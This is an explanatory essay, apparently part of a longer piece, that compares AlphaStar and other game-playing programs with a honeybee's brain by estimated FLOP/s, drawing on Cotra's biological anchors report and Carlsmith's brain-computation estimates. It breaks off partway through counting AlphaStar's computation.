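# Comparing game-playing AI to animal brains by the computation each uses

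## What it means to say that a game program computes as much as a honeybee

Forecasters of artificial intelligence sometimes compare a computer program with an animal by how much computation each does. They estimate the computation in the animal's brain in the units engineers use for computers, count the program's computation in the same units, and match the program to the animal with the nearest figure, such as a worm, an insect or a mouse. The practice grew out of an older argument, which Ajeya Cotra, in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, traced to Marvin Minsky, Ray Kurzweil and others in the 1990s. That argument was to estimate the human brain's computation, follow the falling price of computation, and expect human-level AI once a machine of that power costs perhaps a thousand dollars. Smaller animals offer a check along the way, because one can ask whether a machine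 that already matches an insect's brain in computation also does what an insect does.

The best-known case comes from Cotra's own *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a long report on when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. She wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on risks from AI, and used the term to mean AI with an effect on the world as large as the industrial revolution's. The "biological anchors" are quantities of computation in biology, such as the output of a human brain, on which she based her estimates. She released the report as a draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), that the numbers were still "very much in flux".

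Scott Alexander reviewed the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* in February 2022. He paraphrased Cotra as claiming that the StarCraft program built by the AI company DeepMind has "about as much inferential compute as a honeybee" and subjectively seems about equally impressive. Alexander said he had no idea what this meant, and asked, "Impressive at what? Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?"

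It is not obvious what it means to say that a StarCraft program computes as much as a honeybee, because the program works by arithmetic and a bee's brain does not.

### The programs and the units

AlphaStar is a DeepMind neural network that plays StarCraft II, a video game in which players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Deep Blue is the IBM chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match.

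A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures an amount of computation, and FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate, much as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour. The two are easy to confuse, which can lead to serious errors. Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that runs at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s; a job of 10³⁰ FLOP would take it 10¹³ seconds, or about 300,000 years. Nearly all quantities in this field are given in powers of ten, and an order of magnitude is a factor of ten.

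Older comparisons use MIPS (millions of instructions per second), the unit the roboticist Hans Moravec preferred. An instruction may add two numbers, fetch a number from memory, or jump to another line of the program, so there is no fixed conversion from MIPS to FLOP/s.

A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is a connection through which one neuron signals to another. An artificial neural network has parameters, adjustable numbers that determine how strongly one part of the network affects the next, so people often liken a parameter to a synapse. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, writes in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that Cotra's method more or less equates the two. By that measure, a human brain with a hundred trillion synapses corresponds to a network with a hundred trillion parameters. These figures are rough, since Alexander puts the number of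 synapses ten times higher.

A forward pass is one run of a network from input to output. The simplest kind of network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition per pass. A hypothetical network of this kind with 50 million parameters would need about 100 million FLOP per pass, or 10⁹ FLOP/s at ten passes a second.

That rate is the network's inference compute, the computation a trained system uses while it acts (also called runtime or inferential compute). Training compute is the total used to produce the system. During training, a network makes an enormous number of attempts, and a procedure adjusts its parameters slightly after each batch. Training compute is far larger than inference compute. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could run on a machine perhaps ten times as powerful as an ordinary desktop, by Alexander's account, but training it on that kind of machine would have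 taken tens or hundreds of years.

The honeybee claim covers only inference compute, not the compute used to train AlphaStar. It is hard to say what in the bee would correspond to that training, because a bee learns during its short life but also starts with a nervous system that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra faced the same choice between lifetime learning and evolution with humans. In Alexander's summary, one human childhood takes about 10²⁴ FLOP, and all evolution since the first neurons took about 10⁴¹. Comparing a working program with a working brain at least avoids having to choose between them.

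### Five steps from a bee to a conclusion about AI

An argument of this kind has five steps: estimate the brain's computation, count the program's, match the two, judge what each can do, and draw a conclusion.

Estimating the brain's computation requires deciding what counts as a FLOP in a brain. In the interview with Filan, Cotra approaches this by asking what hardware you would need to run the brain's "software" at the brain's own speed, if you knew that software. Her colleague Joe Carlsmith tried to answer this for humans in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, with separate estimates for signals crossing synapses, for the process that makes a neuron fire or stay silent, and for learning. Such an estimate will be too low if the model leaves out a part of the cell where something important happens, and too high if it reproduces biological detail that makes no difference to behaviour. Cotra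 said people usually objected that the estimates were too low, because they felt that an organ so mysterious must be doing more than one simple operation per signal.

Even for a program that engineers built, someone has to decide which operations to count. AlphaZero uses tree search, examining many possible future moves before choosing one, so a single forward pass is only a small fraction of the computation it uses for each move. Deep Blue did much of its work on custom chess chips that did not perform floating-point arithmetic, so any FLOP/s figure for it converts other kinds of operations into floating-point equivalents. Quoting the hardware's maximum speed also overstates the computation when the program uses only part of that capacity.

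The comparison is also uneven because the program's figure counts every operation it performs, wasteful or not, while the brain's figure, on Cotra's definition, is the computation a computer would need to do the brain's job. Someone might write a program that plays StarCraft as well as AlphaStar with fewer operations, and the standard used for brains would then take that program's figure instead of AlphaStar's.

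Comparing a program with a bee by computation per second requires deciding what counts as a second for the program. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022), a guide to Cotra's report, explains that she measured a model's computation per "subjective second", the time the model takes to process as much data as a human processes in one second. People read three or four words a second, so a language model that ran at a thousand times the brain's FLOP/s but also read three or four thousand words a second would match the brain on this measure. StarCraft runs in real time, so a second of play is much the same for the program as for its opponent. Chess does not, and a chess program that spends a minute on a move instead of a second does sixty times as much computation at the same FLOP/s. The measure needs to be adapted somewhat for a bee, because Cotra defined it by how much data a human processes.

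The comparison is also imprecise. Carlsmith's range for the human brain runs from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, two orders of magnitude either side of the middle. If an estimate for a bee is no better than that, "as much as a honeybee" covers anything from a hundredth of a honeybee to a hundred honeybees. A factor of a hundred is also the difference between a mouse and a human in the synapse counts that Karnofsky cites, a trillion for the mouse and a hundred trillion for the human. The ranking of the animals is more reliable, because a mistake about how much computation one synapse does would shift the estimates for every brain in the same direction. Such a mistake would still change where the program ranks among the animals.

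Alexander's question becomes difficult when we judge what the program and the bee can each do. In December 2018, AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft players, the first time an AI had done so. Korzekwa (2019) explains in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* why it is hard to say, even after that result, how good the program is compared with a human player. Many observers complained that it won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa thought they were mostly right, though he found the matter harder to settle than it looked. A bee doesn't play StarCraft at all. It finds flowers, remembers the way home and shows other bees where the food is, none of which AlphaStar does.

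Cotra told Filan that she distrusted forecasts that extrapolate from how impressive AI has looked over the decades, because people cannot agree on how to measure impressiveness. Some had told her that AI had automated a tenth of a percent of jobs and was a thousand years off. Others thought that AI had solved vision, hearing, language and motor control, and that these only had to be put together. One possible scale she listed ran from bee to fish to bird to primate. She favoured biological quantities because they are at least somewhat measurable. Yet the claim that AlphaStar and a honeybee are about equally impressive checks the measurable quantity against impressiveness, which has no agreed measure.

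Even a very rough judgement of ability can rule things out. If programs that used about as much computation as a honeybee's brain had been writing good novels in 2019, or had been unable to learn anything, it would have been clear without a scale of impressiveness that machines and brains were getting very different results from similar amounts of computation. Karnofsky uses the comparison this way. He writes that the large models of the years before 2020 fall roughly in the range of a honeybee's brain, and so asks whether they seem "as smart as insects". If models seem more capable than animals of their size, forecasters are probably overestimating how big a model they need, and if models seem less capable, forecasters are probably underestimating it. This is a reasonable way to detect a gross mismatch, but finding none doesn't show that the models and animals are about equally capable.

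To draw her conclusion, Cotra finally had to decide how large a transformative model would have to be relative to a human brain. She drew on the animal comparisons and on comparisons between human designs and evolved ones. She told Filan that cameras still do worse than eyes, while solar panels convert sunlight better than leaves but cost far more to make. Human designs tended to be worse by a couple of orders of magnitude. She reduced that gap by one order of magnitude because a transformative model need not do everything a brain does, and settled on a model ten times the size of the brain, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This step is risky because a human brain is vastly larger than a bee's, and a ratio between machine and brain computation that held for insects might not hold for people. The honeybee also had little influence on the overall forecast, which put the median date near 2050. In Astral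 Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judged that date about twenty years too late and mainly blamed her estimate of progress in algorithms.

### Three claims in one sentence

A person who says that AlphaStar is "at the level of a honeybee" could mean any of these:

1. The program and the bee's brain do about the same amount of computation per second.
2. The program and the bee are about equally capable.
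3. The program and the bee get about the same capability out of each unit of computation.

A game program computes as much as a honeybee if both perform the same amount of computation per second. This does not imply that they are equally capable or equally efficient, where efficiency is capability divided by computation per second. When their computation is equal, they are equally efficient exactly when they are equally capable.

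Before training, AlphaStar's parameters are random numbers, but the network already has its full size, and a forward pass takes as many FLOP as it will after training. If the trained program, which can beat professionals, matches a honeybee in inference compute, then so does the untrained one, which can barely play StarCraft. A figure for inference compute, however exact, therefore cannot establish how capable a system is or how efficiently it uses its computation.

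Alexander makes a similar point by imagining a Victorian scientist who wonders when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist reasons that because the moon travels through space, ships will do so once they are as wide as the moon.

The parable is a little unfair to Cotra's method, which doesn't depend on a logical entailment. Computation has something to do with what a brain or a network can achieve, whereas width has nothing to do with why the moon stays up. The method can be defended as an empirical guess that a thoroughly trained network and an animal shaped by long evolution will tend to have similar capabilities if they use similar amounts of computation. That may well be true, but the honeybee comparison was meant to be evidence for this guess, so the capabilities have to be judged without assuming it. Someone who already knows that AlphaStar uses about as much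 computation as a bee may find it about as impressive as a bee partly for that reason.

Assuming equal efficiency raises a further problem, because K/C only makes sense if capability is a number that can be divided, and nobody knows what half a honeybee's capability would be. Researchers usually avoid this problem by fixing a level of performance on one task and comparing the computation that different systems need to reach it. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, in a study that Cotra relied on, found that the FLOP needed to train image-recognition programs to the same performance fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019, so programs that do the same job can differ more than fortyfold in efficiency. Nobody can run the corresponding test on AlphaStar and the honeybee, because there is no task that both perform.

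## Estimating the computation of an animal brain

Researchers can't measure a brain's FLOP/s directly, so they have to infer it. The estimates that matter for the honeybee use two methods. One takes a piece of nervous tissue whose function engineers already know how to program, and scales up the computation that program needs by the size of the brain. The other counts the signals that pass between neurons and assigns a number of FLOP to each. Both methods were first developed to estimate the human brain's computation, and people apply them to bees by putting a bee's smaller numbers into the same formula. This carries over many assumptions that nobody has checked in bees.

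### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started his estimate from the retina, a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He wrote vision programs for robots, so he knew roughly how much computation a computer needs to do the retina's job.

The retina sends its output to the brain through about a million nerve fibres. Each fibre covers one patch of the image and signals a difference in brightness, either between neighbouring points (an edge) or between one moment and the next (a movement). A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection, and the retina seems to get through about ten images a second. That gives:

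1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the brain does as much computation per unit volume as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec thought the near parity between the chess computer Deep Blue and Kasparov supported this figure.

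He then divided the 100 million MIPS among the brain's 100 billion neurons, which gives each neuron 1,000 instructions per second. At that rate, a housefly with 100,000 neurons comes to 100 MIPS, about the same as the computer in Navlab, an experimental self-driving vehicle. A honeybee has about a million neurons and comes to 1,000 MIPS, the same as his estimate for one human retina. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and would come to 0.3 MIPS, less than the 0.5 MIPS of the original 1984 Macintosh.

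The worm suggests that a computer can be fast enough to match an animal's brain before anyone knows how to program it to do so. Biologists have had a map of the worm's wiring since 1986, and by this scale a home computer of the 1980s had enough computing power to match its brain. Yet Carlsmith (2020) reported in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that nobody had built a simulated worm that behaves like the real one across a wide range of situations. He doubted that a shortage of FLOP/s was the main obstacle.

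The scaling also assumes that all nervous tissue does the same amount of computation for its size, and Moravec's own figures make this hard to believe. He estimates that the retina, with about 100 million neurons, does 10⁹ instructions per second, or 10 per neuron. His figure for the whole brain works out to 1,000 per neuron. The two differ because he scales by size, and the brain is 100,000 times as large as the retina but has only 1,000 times as many neurons. Scaling by neuron count instead would give 1 million MIPS for a human, a hundredth of his figure.

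Moravec preferred to compare the retina and the brain by size because retinal neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, and he argued that evolution can shrink neurons while the total energy and materials they need stay the same. Anders Sandberg, who has studied what it would take to emulate a brain on a computer, replied that the two differ too much in structure for a comparison of volumes, and preferred to count neurons. It is hard to say who is right. But if size is the better guide, Moravec's rating of the housefly looks odd, because he based it on the fly's number of neurons and a rate he had worked out for human neurons. At the retinal rate of 10 instructions per second per neuron, the fly would rate 1 MIPS and the honeybee 10 MIPS.

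The insect ratings are also doubtful because 1,000 instructions per second may be too low a figure for an insect neuron. Moravec says it is probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He means it as an average for very efficient programs that imitate what a thousand neurons do together, which makes sense where many neurons share the same work. But in the same article he describes insects as hardwired from birth, with each neuron having its own links and function, so a program would have much less shared work to combine. The worm has fewer than a thousand neurons in total, too few for such an average.

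Even the figure for the retina may be wrong. Carlsmith points out that it covers only edges and movements, and that biologists have since found that retinal cells also respond ahead of a moving object, signal when an expected flash fails to arrive, and adjust to changes in light. He also looked at two artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output when it views natural images. The one trained on salamander retinas needs about 10⁷ FLOP/s for each output cell, and the one trained on primate retinas needs about 10⁸. The corresponding figure in the 1998 calculation is 1,000 instructions per second.

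At these rates per cell, the million output cells of one retina come to 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Carlsmith scaled all three retina estimates up to a whole brain by mass, volume, number of neurons, number of synapses and energy use in turn. These retina-based estimates range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ FLOP/s, a factor of a hundred million.

He puts little weight on the top of that spread, with good reason. The size of the two networks depends partly on their designers' choices, and nobody had shown that smaller ones would fail. An image-recognition network that runs at about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s takes in larger pictures than the salamander network and recognises the objects in them, which a retina can't do. The two networks also had a stricter task than the robot programs. They had to predict the exact electrical signals that the retina sends, while the robot programs only had to find edges.

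### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the mechanistic method. A process inside a neuron can affect what an animal does only if it affects the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. So he budgets for the signals and leaves out the rest of the cell's chemistry. Apart from learning, the formula is:

FLOP/s = (synapses × firings per second × FLOP per firing) + (neurons × FLOP/s per neuron)

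The part before the plus sign covers what happens at synapses. When a neuron fires, a brief electrical pulse, or spike, travels to its synapses and pushes the voltage of each receiving neuron slightly up or down. The part after the plus sign covers how all those pushes determine whether the receiving neuron fires.

For humans, he assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Many older estimates assumed 10 or 100. He thinks 100 is too high, mainly because spikes use energy. He cites a 2003 calculation in which Lennie estimated the average rate in the human cortex at 0.16 spikes a second. At 1.8, the spikes would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13, more than the whole body does.

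The estimate for one spike at a synapse ranges from 1 to 100 FLOP. The low figure counts a single addition, because the spike's effect is to add a number to a voltage. Multiplying first would take a second FLOP, but this is unnecessary because a spike is either present or absent. The high figure includes 40 FLOP that one researcher, Sarpeshkar, budgets for tracking how the effect of a real spike builds up and fades over some milliseconds. The remaining 60 FLOP allow for whatever else happens at a synapse.

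For the neuron itself he considers three levels of detail:

- A unit like those in artificial neural networks adds up its inputs and applies one simple operation. If it does this every 10 milliseconds, it costs about 100 FLOP/s.
- A model by Izhikevich uses two equations to reproduce many of the firing patterns that neuroscientists see in real neurons. It takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or roughly 10⁴ FLOP/s.
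- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic of neuroscience, follows the electric currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. It takes 120 FLOP for every tenth of a millisecond, or roughly 10⁶ FLOP/s.

Assuming 100 billion neurons, Carlsmith estimates that the neurons and the synapses each require between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. He allows up to the same again for learning. He adds nothing for the brain's other ways of signalling, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, mainly because he has the impression that computational neuroscientists treat them as secondary. This gives him an overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

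Carlsmith explains that he did not work out his estimates for synapses, neurons and learning separately, so their similarity gives little reason for extra confidence in them. He began with one FLOP per spike, saw that one or two extra orders of magnitude would cover many complications, and chose the ends of the ranges accordingly. He says his choices of "low" and "high" are neither principled nor fully independent. He judges that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to do what a human brain does, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

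He tried three other methods as checks. His functional method generalizes the retina approach, and he also applied it to the visual cortex, which processes images. Comparing the visual cortex with image-recognition networks gave 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but he had to make up the share of the cortex that does the networks' job. The limit method uses the minimum energy that physics says it takes to erase one bit of information. At that minimum, a brain that runs on 20 watts can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. This would be a firm ceiling on the brain's computation if every operation had to erase bits. In principle a computer can avoid nearly all erasing, so the method must also assume that the brain doesn't avoid it, which several physicists he consulted found plausible. The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information around. The research group AI Impacts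 used it to get 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but Carlsmith did not investigate that result closely.

Other researchers have arrived at very different numbers. A 2008 study by Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computation needed to simulate the human brain at several levels of detail, from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a model of populations of neurons to 10⁴³ for one that tracks individual molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, the consensus seemed to lie between their figures of 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵, entirely above Carlsmith's range, although people who attend such a workshop are not a random sample. Many published estimates do fall inside or near his range, but most of them also multiply the number of synapses by firing rate, so they would share any error in that approach.

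### The honeybee, worked through

The neurobiologists Menzel and Giurfa give the honeybee a million neurons and a billion synapses. With these counts, and every other input taken from the human estimate, the formula gives:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| Firings per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per firing | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Cost of synapses (FLOP/s) | 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 10¹¹ |
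| Neurons | 10⁶ | 10⁶ | 10⁶ |
| FLOP/s per neuron | 10² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ |
| Cost of neurons (FLOP/s) | 10⁸ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
| Total (FLOP/s) | 2 × 10⁸ | 1.3 × 10¹⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Each central estimate is the midpoint of its range on a logarithmic scale. The high estimates are about 5,000 times the low ones. A program that runs at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s therefore uses a little less computation than one honeybee brain by the central estimate, as much as fifty honeybee brains by the low estimate, and about a hundredth as much as one by the high estimate.

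On the central figures, simulating the neurons takes more computation than simulating the synapses, even though each neuron has a thousand synapses. Each synapse receives a spike about once every three seconds, so a neuron's synapses together receive about 300 spikes a second. At 10 FLOP per spike, this requires 3,000 FLOP/s. The neuron itself requires 10,000 FLOP/s because the simulation updates it every millisecond, whether or not anything has happened to it. Human neurons have more synapses, between 1,000 and 10,000 each, so in the human estimate neurons and synapses require about the same amount of computation.

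The central estimate for the bee therefore depends mostly on the decision to update every neuron a thousand times a second. That may be unnecessary. Paul Christiano, an adviser on the human estimate, suggested that a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a period and then work out when it would have fired. Sarpeshkar counts a neuron's computation only when it fires, at 1,200 FLOP per firing. At 0.3 firings a second, this comes to 360 FLOP/s per neuron, and the total for the bee drops to about 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOP/s.

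Only the two counts in the table come from bees. Carlsmith chose the firing rate, the computation per spike and the computation per neuron with the human brain in mind. The firing rate seems the most doubtful of these, since the main argument for it is an energy budget for the human cortex, and a bee's brain has a different energy supply. Moravec thought flying insects seem to be a few times faster than humans, which might mean more spikes per second. If a bee's synapses each received ten spikes a second, they would require 10¹¹ FLOP/s at the central value for computation per spike, and the total for the bee would be about eight times the figure in the table.

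Some insect neurons may not fit the formula. Carlsmith notes that certain neurons, including some in invertebrates, release their signalling chemical continuously, in amounts that vary with their voltage, without having to fire. Counting spikes misses this signalling. A simulation would have to update such synapses at short intervals, as it does neurons. At the extreme, if all of the bee's billion synapses needed one FLOP every millisecond, they alone would require 10¹² FLOP/s, just under the highest estimate in the table.

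There is some reason to apply estimates of computation per neuron in the human brain to animal brains. Two of the experts Carlsmith spoke to argued that the first neurons in evolution probably did something very simple, and that evolution tends to recombine such parts rather than make each one perform elaborate computation. Neurons in a human brain don't look very different from those in much simpler animals. If this is right, an estimate that fits human neurons should roughly fit animal neurons too. The argument also supports low estimates for both.

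The table leaves out learning, although bees do learn. The rules modellers commonly use to strengthen or weaken a synapse take a few FLOP per update. An extra 10 FLOP per spike would raise the central total from 1.3 × 10¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10¹⁰, a small increase compared with the rest of the total.

The top of the range needs every input to be high at once, which is possible because the errors may not cancel. Carlsmith points out that if synapses turn out to do complicated things that a model can't simplify, the branches of the neuron probably do so too. Errors of this kind would leave the ratio between humans and bees much the same, at about 75,000 to one on the central figures and 100,000 to one by the retina method. The two methods should be expected to agree, because both ratios follow closely from the number of neurons.

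### What simulated insects can tell us

Insect brains are small enough to simulate whole, so they offer a way to test these estimates. Suppose a simulation connected its neurons as in the real animal but used little computation for each one. If it made a virtual insect behave like a real one, the lower estimates would look about right. If only very detailed neuron models worked, the estimates would have to rise.

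Collins (2018), in *The case for emulating insect brains using anatomical "wiring diagrams"*, argues for detailed emulation. Collins proposes mapping the connections between a fruit fly's neurons, of which there are about 135,000, and modeling the electric currents in each neuron's dendrites, the branches on which it receives signals. The models would need this detail because signals can interact in the branches before they reach the cell body.

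An early simulation of the fly's brain, Flysim, was much simpler. It was built from images of more than 20,000 fly neurons, about 15% of the total, with synapse locations estimated from how close the neurons came to one another and how often they touched. Each simulated neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Izhikevich gives 5 to 13 FLOP per millisecond for such models, so 20,000 of them would need between 1 × 10⁸ and 2.6 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, not counting synapses. A whole fly brain would need about 10⁹ FLOP/s, and a honeybee's between 5 × 10⁹ and 1.3 × 10¹⁰.

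This agrees with the central estimate for the bee, but only because that estimate assumes a neuron model that needs about the same amount of computation. Whether the simulation works matters more. Flysim was compared with a version whose neurons were connected at random. The version with fly-like wiring was less prone to runaway activity and produced more varied patterns of firing, both of which are closer to a real brain. This is evidence that the wiring matters, but it doesn't show whether the neurons were detailed enough, because the comparison did not involve the fly's behaviour.

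Simulations of smaller circuits come closer to a test. One group used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons to model a pathway involved in honeybees' smell learning, and its results were consistent with how bees learn to tell smells apart. Another used Izhikevich neurons to build a rough model of a desert ant's mushroom body, a part of the insect brain involved in learning. After training on views along a path through a virtual landscape, the model could choose the right directions along that path. So simulated neurons that use around 10⁴ FLOP/s each can do some of what an insect does.

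These successes slightly favour the middle of the bee's range over the top. Carlsmith heard the objection that researchers may have explained the circuits that happen to be simple, and that the rest of the brain could be harder. He thought another likely explanation was that scientists do best with circuits whose inputs and outputs they can measure. In either case, a smell pathway and a route-following circuit are a small part of an insect. Collins takes the success of rough models as a sign that more complete ones would reproduce behaviour very realistically. It could equally mean that much of the extra detail is unnecessary.

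The choice of neuron model has an enormous effect on the cost. Carlsmith collected prices for five models of a neuron. Multiplied by the number of neurons in each animal, they give:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Fruit fly | Honeybee | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial network | 10² | 10⁷ | 10⁸ | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich | 10⁴ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, without branches | 10⁶ | 10¹¹ | 10¹² | 10¹⁷ |
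| Deep network trained to imitate a cortical neuron | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10²¹ |
| Detailed model with branches | 10¹³ (very rough) | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁴ |

The deep network comes from Beniaguev and colleagues, who studied how large an artificial network must be to imitate a single neuron. They trained networks to predict the firing of a detailed model of a cortical neuron to the millisecond. This required seven layers and about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If each of a bee's neurons needed that much computation, the bee would need more FLOP/s than the central estimate for a human. A program running at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which is just under one honeybee in the previous table, would equal half a neuron on this estimate.

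I would not conclude that a bee is that complicated, and neither does Carlsmith. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job. They also demanded very exact predictions, which a brain may not need from its neurons. And a system can be hard to predict without being able to compute much. A hurricane, for example, takes a supercomputer to predict but could not be used as one. The group proposed a good test, which is to train a single living neuron to recognise handwritten digits, as a network of that size can. Christiano was very sceptical that it would work, but success would be strong evidence that a neuron can do more than the simple models allow.

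### What a brain's FLOP/s figure can mean

Some of this disagreement is about biology. The rest arises because people use the phrase "the FLOP/s equivalent to the brain" to mean different things. Carlsmith illustrates the problem by comparing the brain to an old bridge. Suppose you want to build a new bridge across the same river and wonder whether you have enough bricks. If the old bridge is made of 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, although a better design might use far fewer. If it is made of steel, you can try to work out how many bricks would do the steel's job. But you can't say how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to until you know what the person asking means by the word.

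He finds four things that people might want to know about a brain:

1. How many FLOP/s would a computer need to perform the same tasks, by whatever means?
2. How many would it need if it also had to work in a brain-like way?
3. How many would it need if the program also had to be one that engineers could actually find, by training or otherwise?
4. How many does the brain perform, in the sense in which a computer chip performs a certain number?

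His own estimate is a cautious answer to the question about tasks. He looks for a number of FLOP/s that is large enough, and doesn't claim to have found the smallest. The question about brain-like computers has no single answer, because it depends on how brain-like the computer must be. A very loose standard makes it the same as the question about tasks, while a very strict one requires simulating every molecule, which takes 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

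Simulating a neural circuit can take far more computation than reproducing what it does. About 30 neurons in the stomach of a crab or lobster produce the rhythms that move the stomach's muscles. Neuroscientists can reproduce those rhythms with 30 Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, which would take about 3 × 10⁷ FLOP/s. If only the rhythm matters, a programmer could write a timer that switches the muscles on and off in the right order, using almost no computation. Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, warns that its chemistry also lets the animal change smoothly between rhythms, which most models can't do. In the locust, a neuron that helps the animal dodge approaching objects seems to use the chemistry of its branches to take a logarithm, multiply and add. Simulating the branches takes a lot of computation, but a computer can do the same calculation directly in a few steps.

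The last of the four questions is how many operations the brain itself performs, and Carlsmith's method could overestimate this number. Suppose an engineer found a computer chip and, not knowing how it worked, treated it as Carlsmith treats a brain. A V100, a graphics chip often used for AI, has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. At one FLOP per transistor per tick, the engineer would estimate that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. This is because a single multiplication uses thousands of transistors, and the engineer has counted each of them separately. An estimate for the brain could be too high for the same reason, if it takes many neurons to carry out one useful step.

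A chip's operations can be counted only because its designers decided what counts as an operation. Nobody designed the brain, so an estimate of its computation depends on what the estimator chooses to measure. Moravec rated a human brain at 10¹⁴ instructions per second because he thought a computer would need that speed to imitate one. In the same article, he rated the same brain at under one instruction per second when it carries out a computer's instructions, as we do when we work out a sum step by step.

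Nobody knows how much computation it would take to reproduce what a bee does, which is the useful number for a comparison with a game-playing program. The figure of 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s is the computation needed to run a fairly simple simulation of the bee's neurons, and nobody has tested whether such a simulation would behave like a bee. If it would, that rate is enough, and a program running at the same rate would probably be using more computation than a bee's abilities require.

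## Counting the computation of a game-playing program

Engineers can count a program's computation more directly than a bee's, because they specified the operations it performs. For a program that plays by running a neural network, the count is the product of three numbers:

FLOP/s = FLOP per forward pass × forward passes per decision × decisions per second

A decision is one choice of what to do next, such as a chess move or an order to a group of soldiers.

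### Why two FLOP per parameter is only a starting point

The usual shortcut for the first number is to count two FLOP per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Some researchers count the two as a single operation, which halves the count.

The bigger problem is that many networks use the same parameter many times in a single pass. A convolutional network processes a board or an image with small grids of parameters called filters, often three squares by three. It lays a filter over one square and its neighbours, multiplies each number there by the matching parameter, adds up the results, and repeats this for every square. On a chessboard, the network uses each filter parameter 64 times per pass, so the shortcut gives a figure 64 times too low.

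Designers share parameters in this way because a pattern that is useful in one part of the board is often useful elsewhere. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) points out that this sharing suits Go, where the rules are the same at every point, better than chess, where pawns move only forward and can advance two squares only from their starting rank.

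The size of the board therefore changes the computation even when the number of parameters stays much the same. A Go board has 361 points, so a convolutional network does 5.6 times as much arithmetic on it as on a chessboard. This roughly matches the timings that Silver and colleagues report for AlphaZero, which during training took 40 milliseconds to examine 800 chess positions and 200 milliseconds to examine 800 Go positions. Shogi's board has 81 squares, which should add about a quarter to the chess time, but the program took twice as long as for chess, so something besides the network's arithmetic must have slowed it down.

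### AlphaStar

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the version of AlphaStar that played anonymously on the game's public server and finished above 99.8% of ranked human players. Its network has 139 million parameters, but it needs only 55 million of them to play. Part of the full network estimates the program's chance of winning, which is used only to guide training.

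AlphaStar doesn't search through possible futures, so it makes one forward pass per decision. At each decision it also chooses how long to wait before it looks at the game again. The wait averages 370 milliseconds, which gives about 2.7 decisions a second. The simple count is then:

55 million parameters × 2 FLOP × 1 pass × 2.7 decisions per second = 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s

This is about a fortieth of the central estimate for a honeybee, 1.3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. The decision rate is probably close to correct, because other figures in the article are similar. A diagram of the system gives a typical wait of about 200 milliseconds, or five decisions a second. By the game's own statistics, AlphaStar took between 183 and 211 effective actions a minute, or 3 to 3.5 a second, depending on which of the three StarCraft races it played. A separate part of the program stops it from taking more than 22 actions in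 any five seconds, or 4.4 a second. Even at five decisions a second, the simple count comes to only 5.5 × 10⁸ FLOP/s.

AlphaStar reuses its parameters within a single decision. It receives the game partly as a list of all the units it can see, and it processes the list by self-attention, a method that applies the same parameters to every item and then compares each item with all the others. These comparisons require additional arithmetic that a parameter count doesn't include. The component that picks which units will carry out an order also runs repeatedly within one decision.

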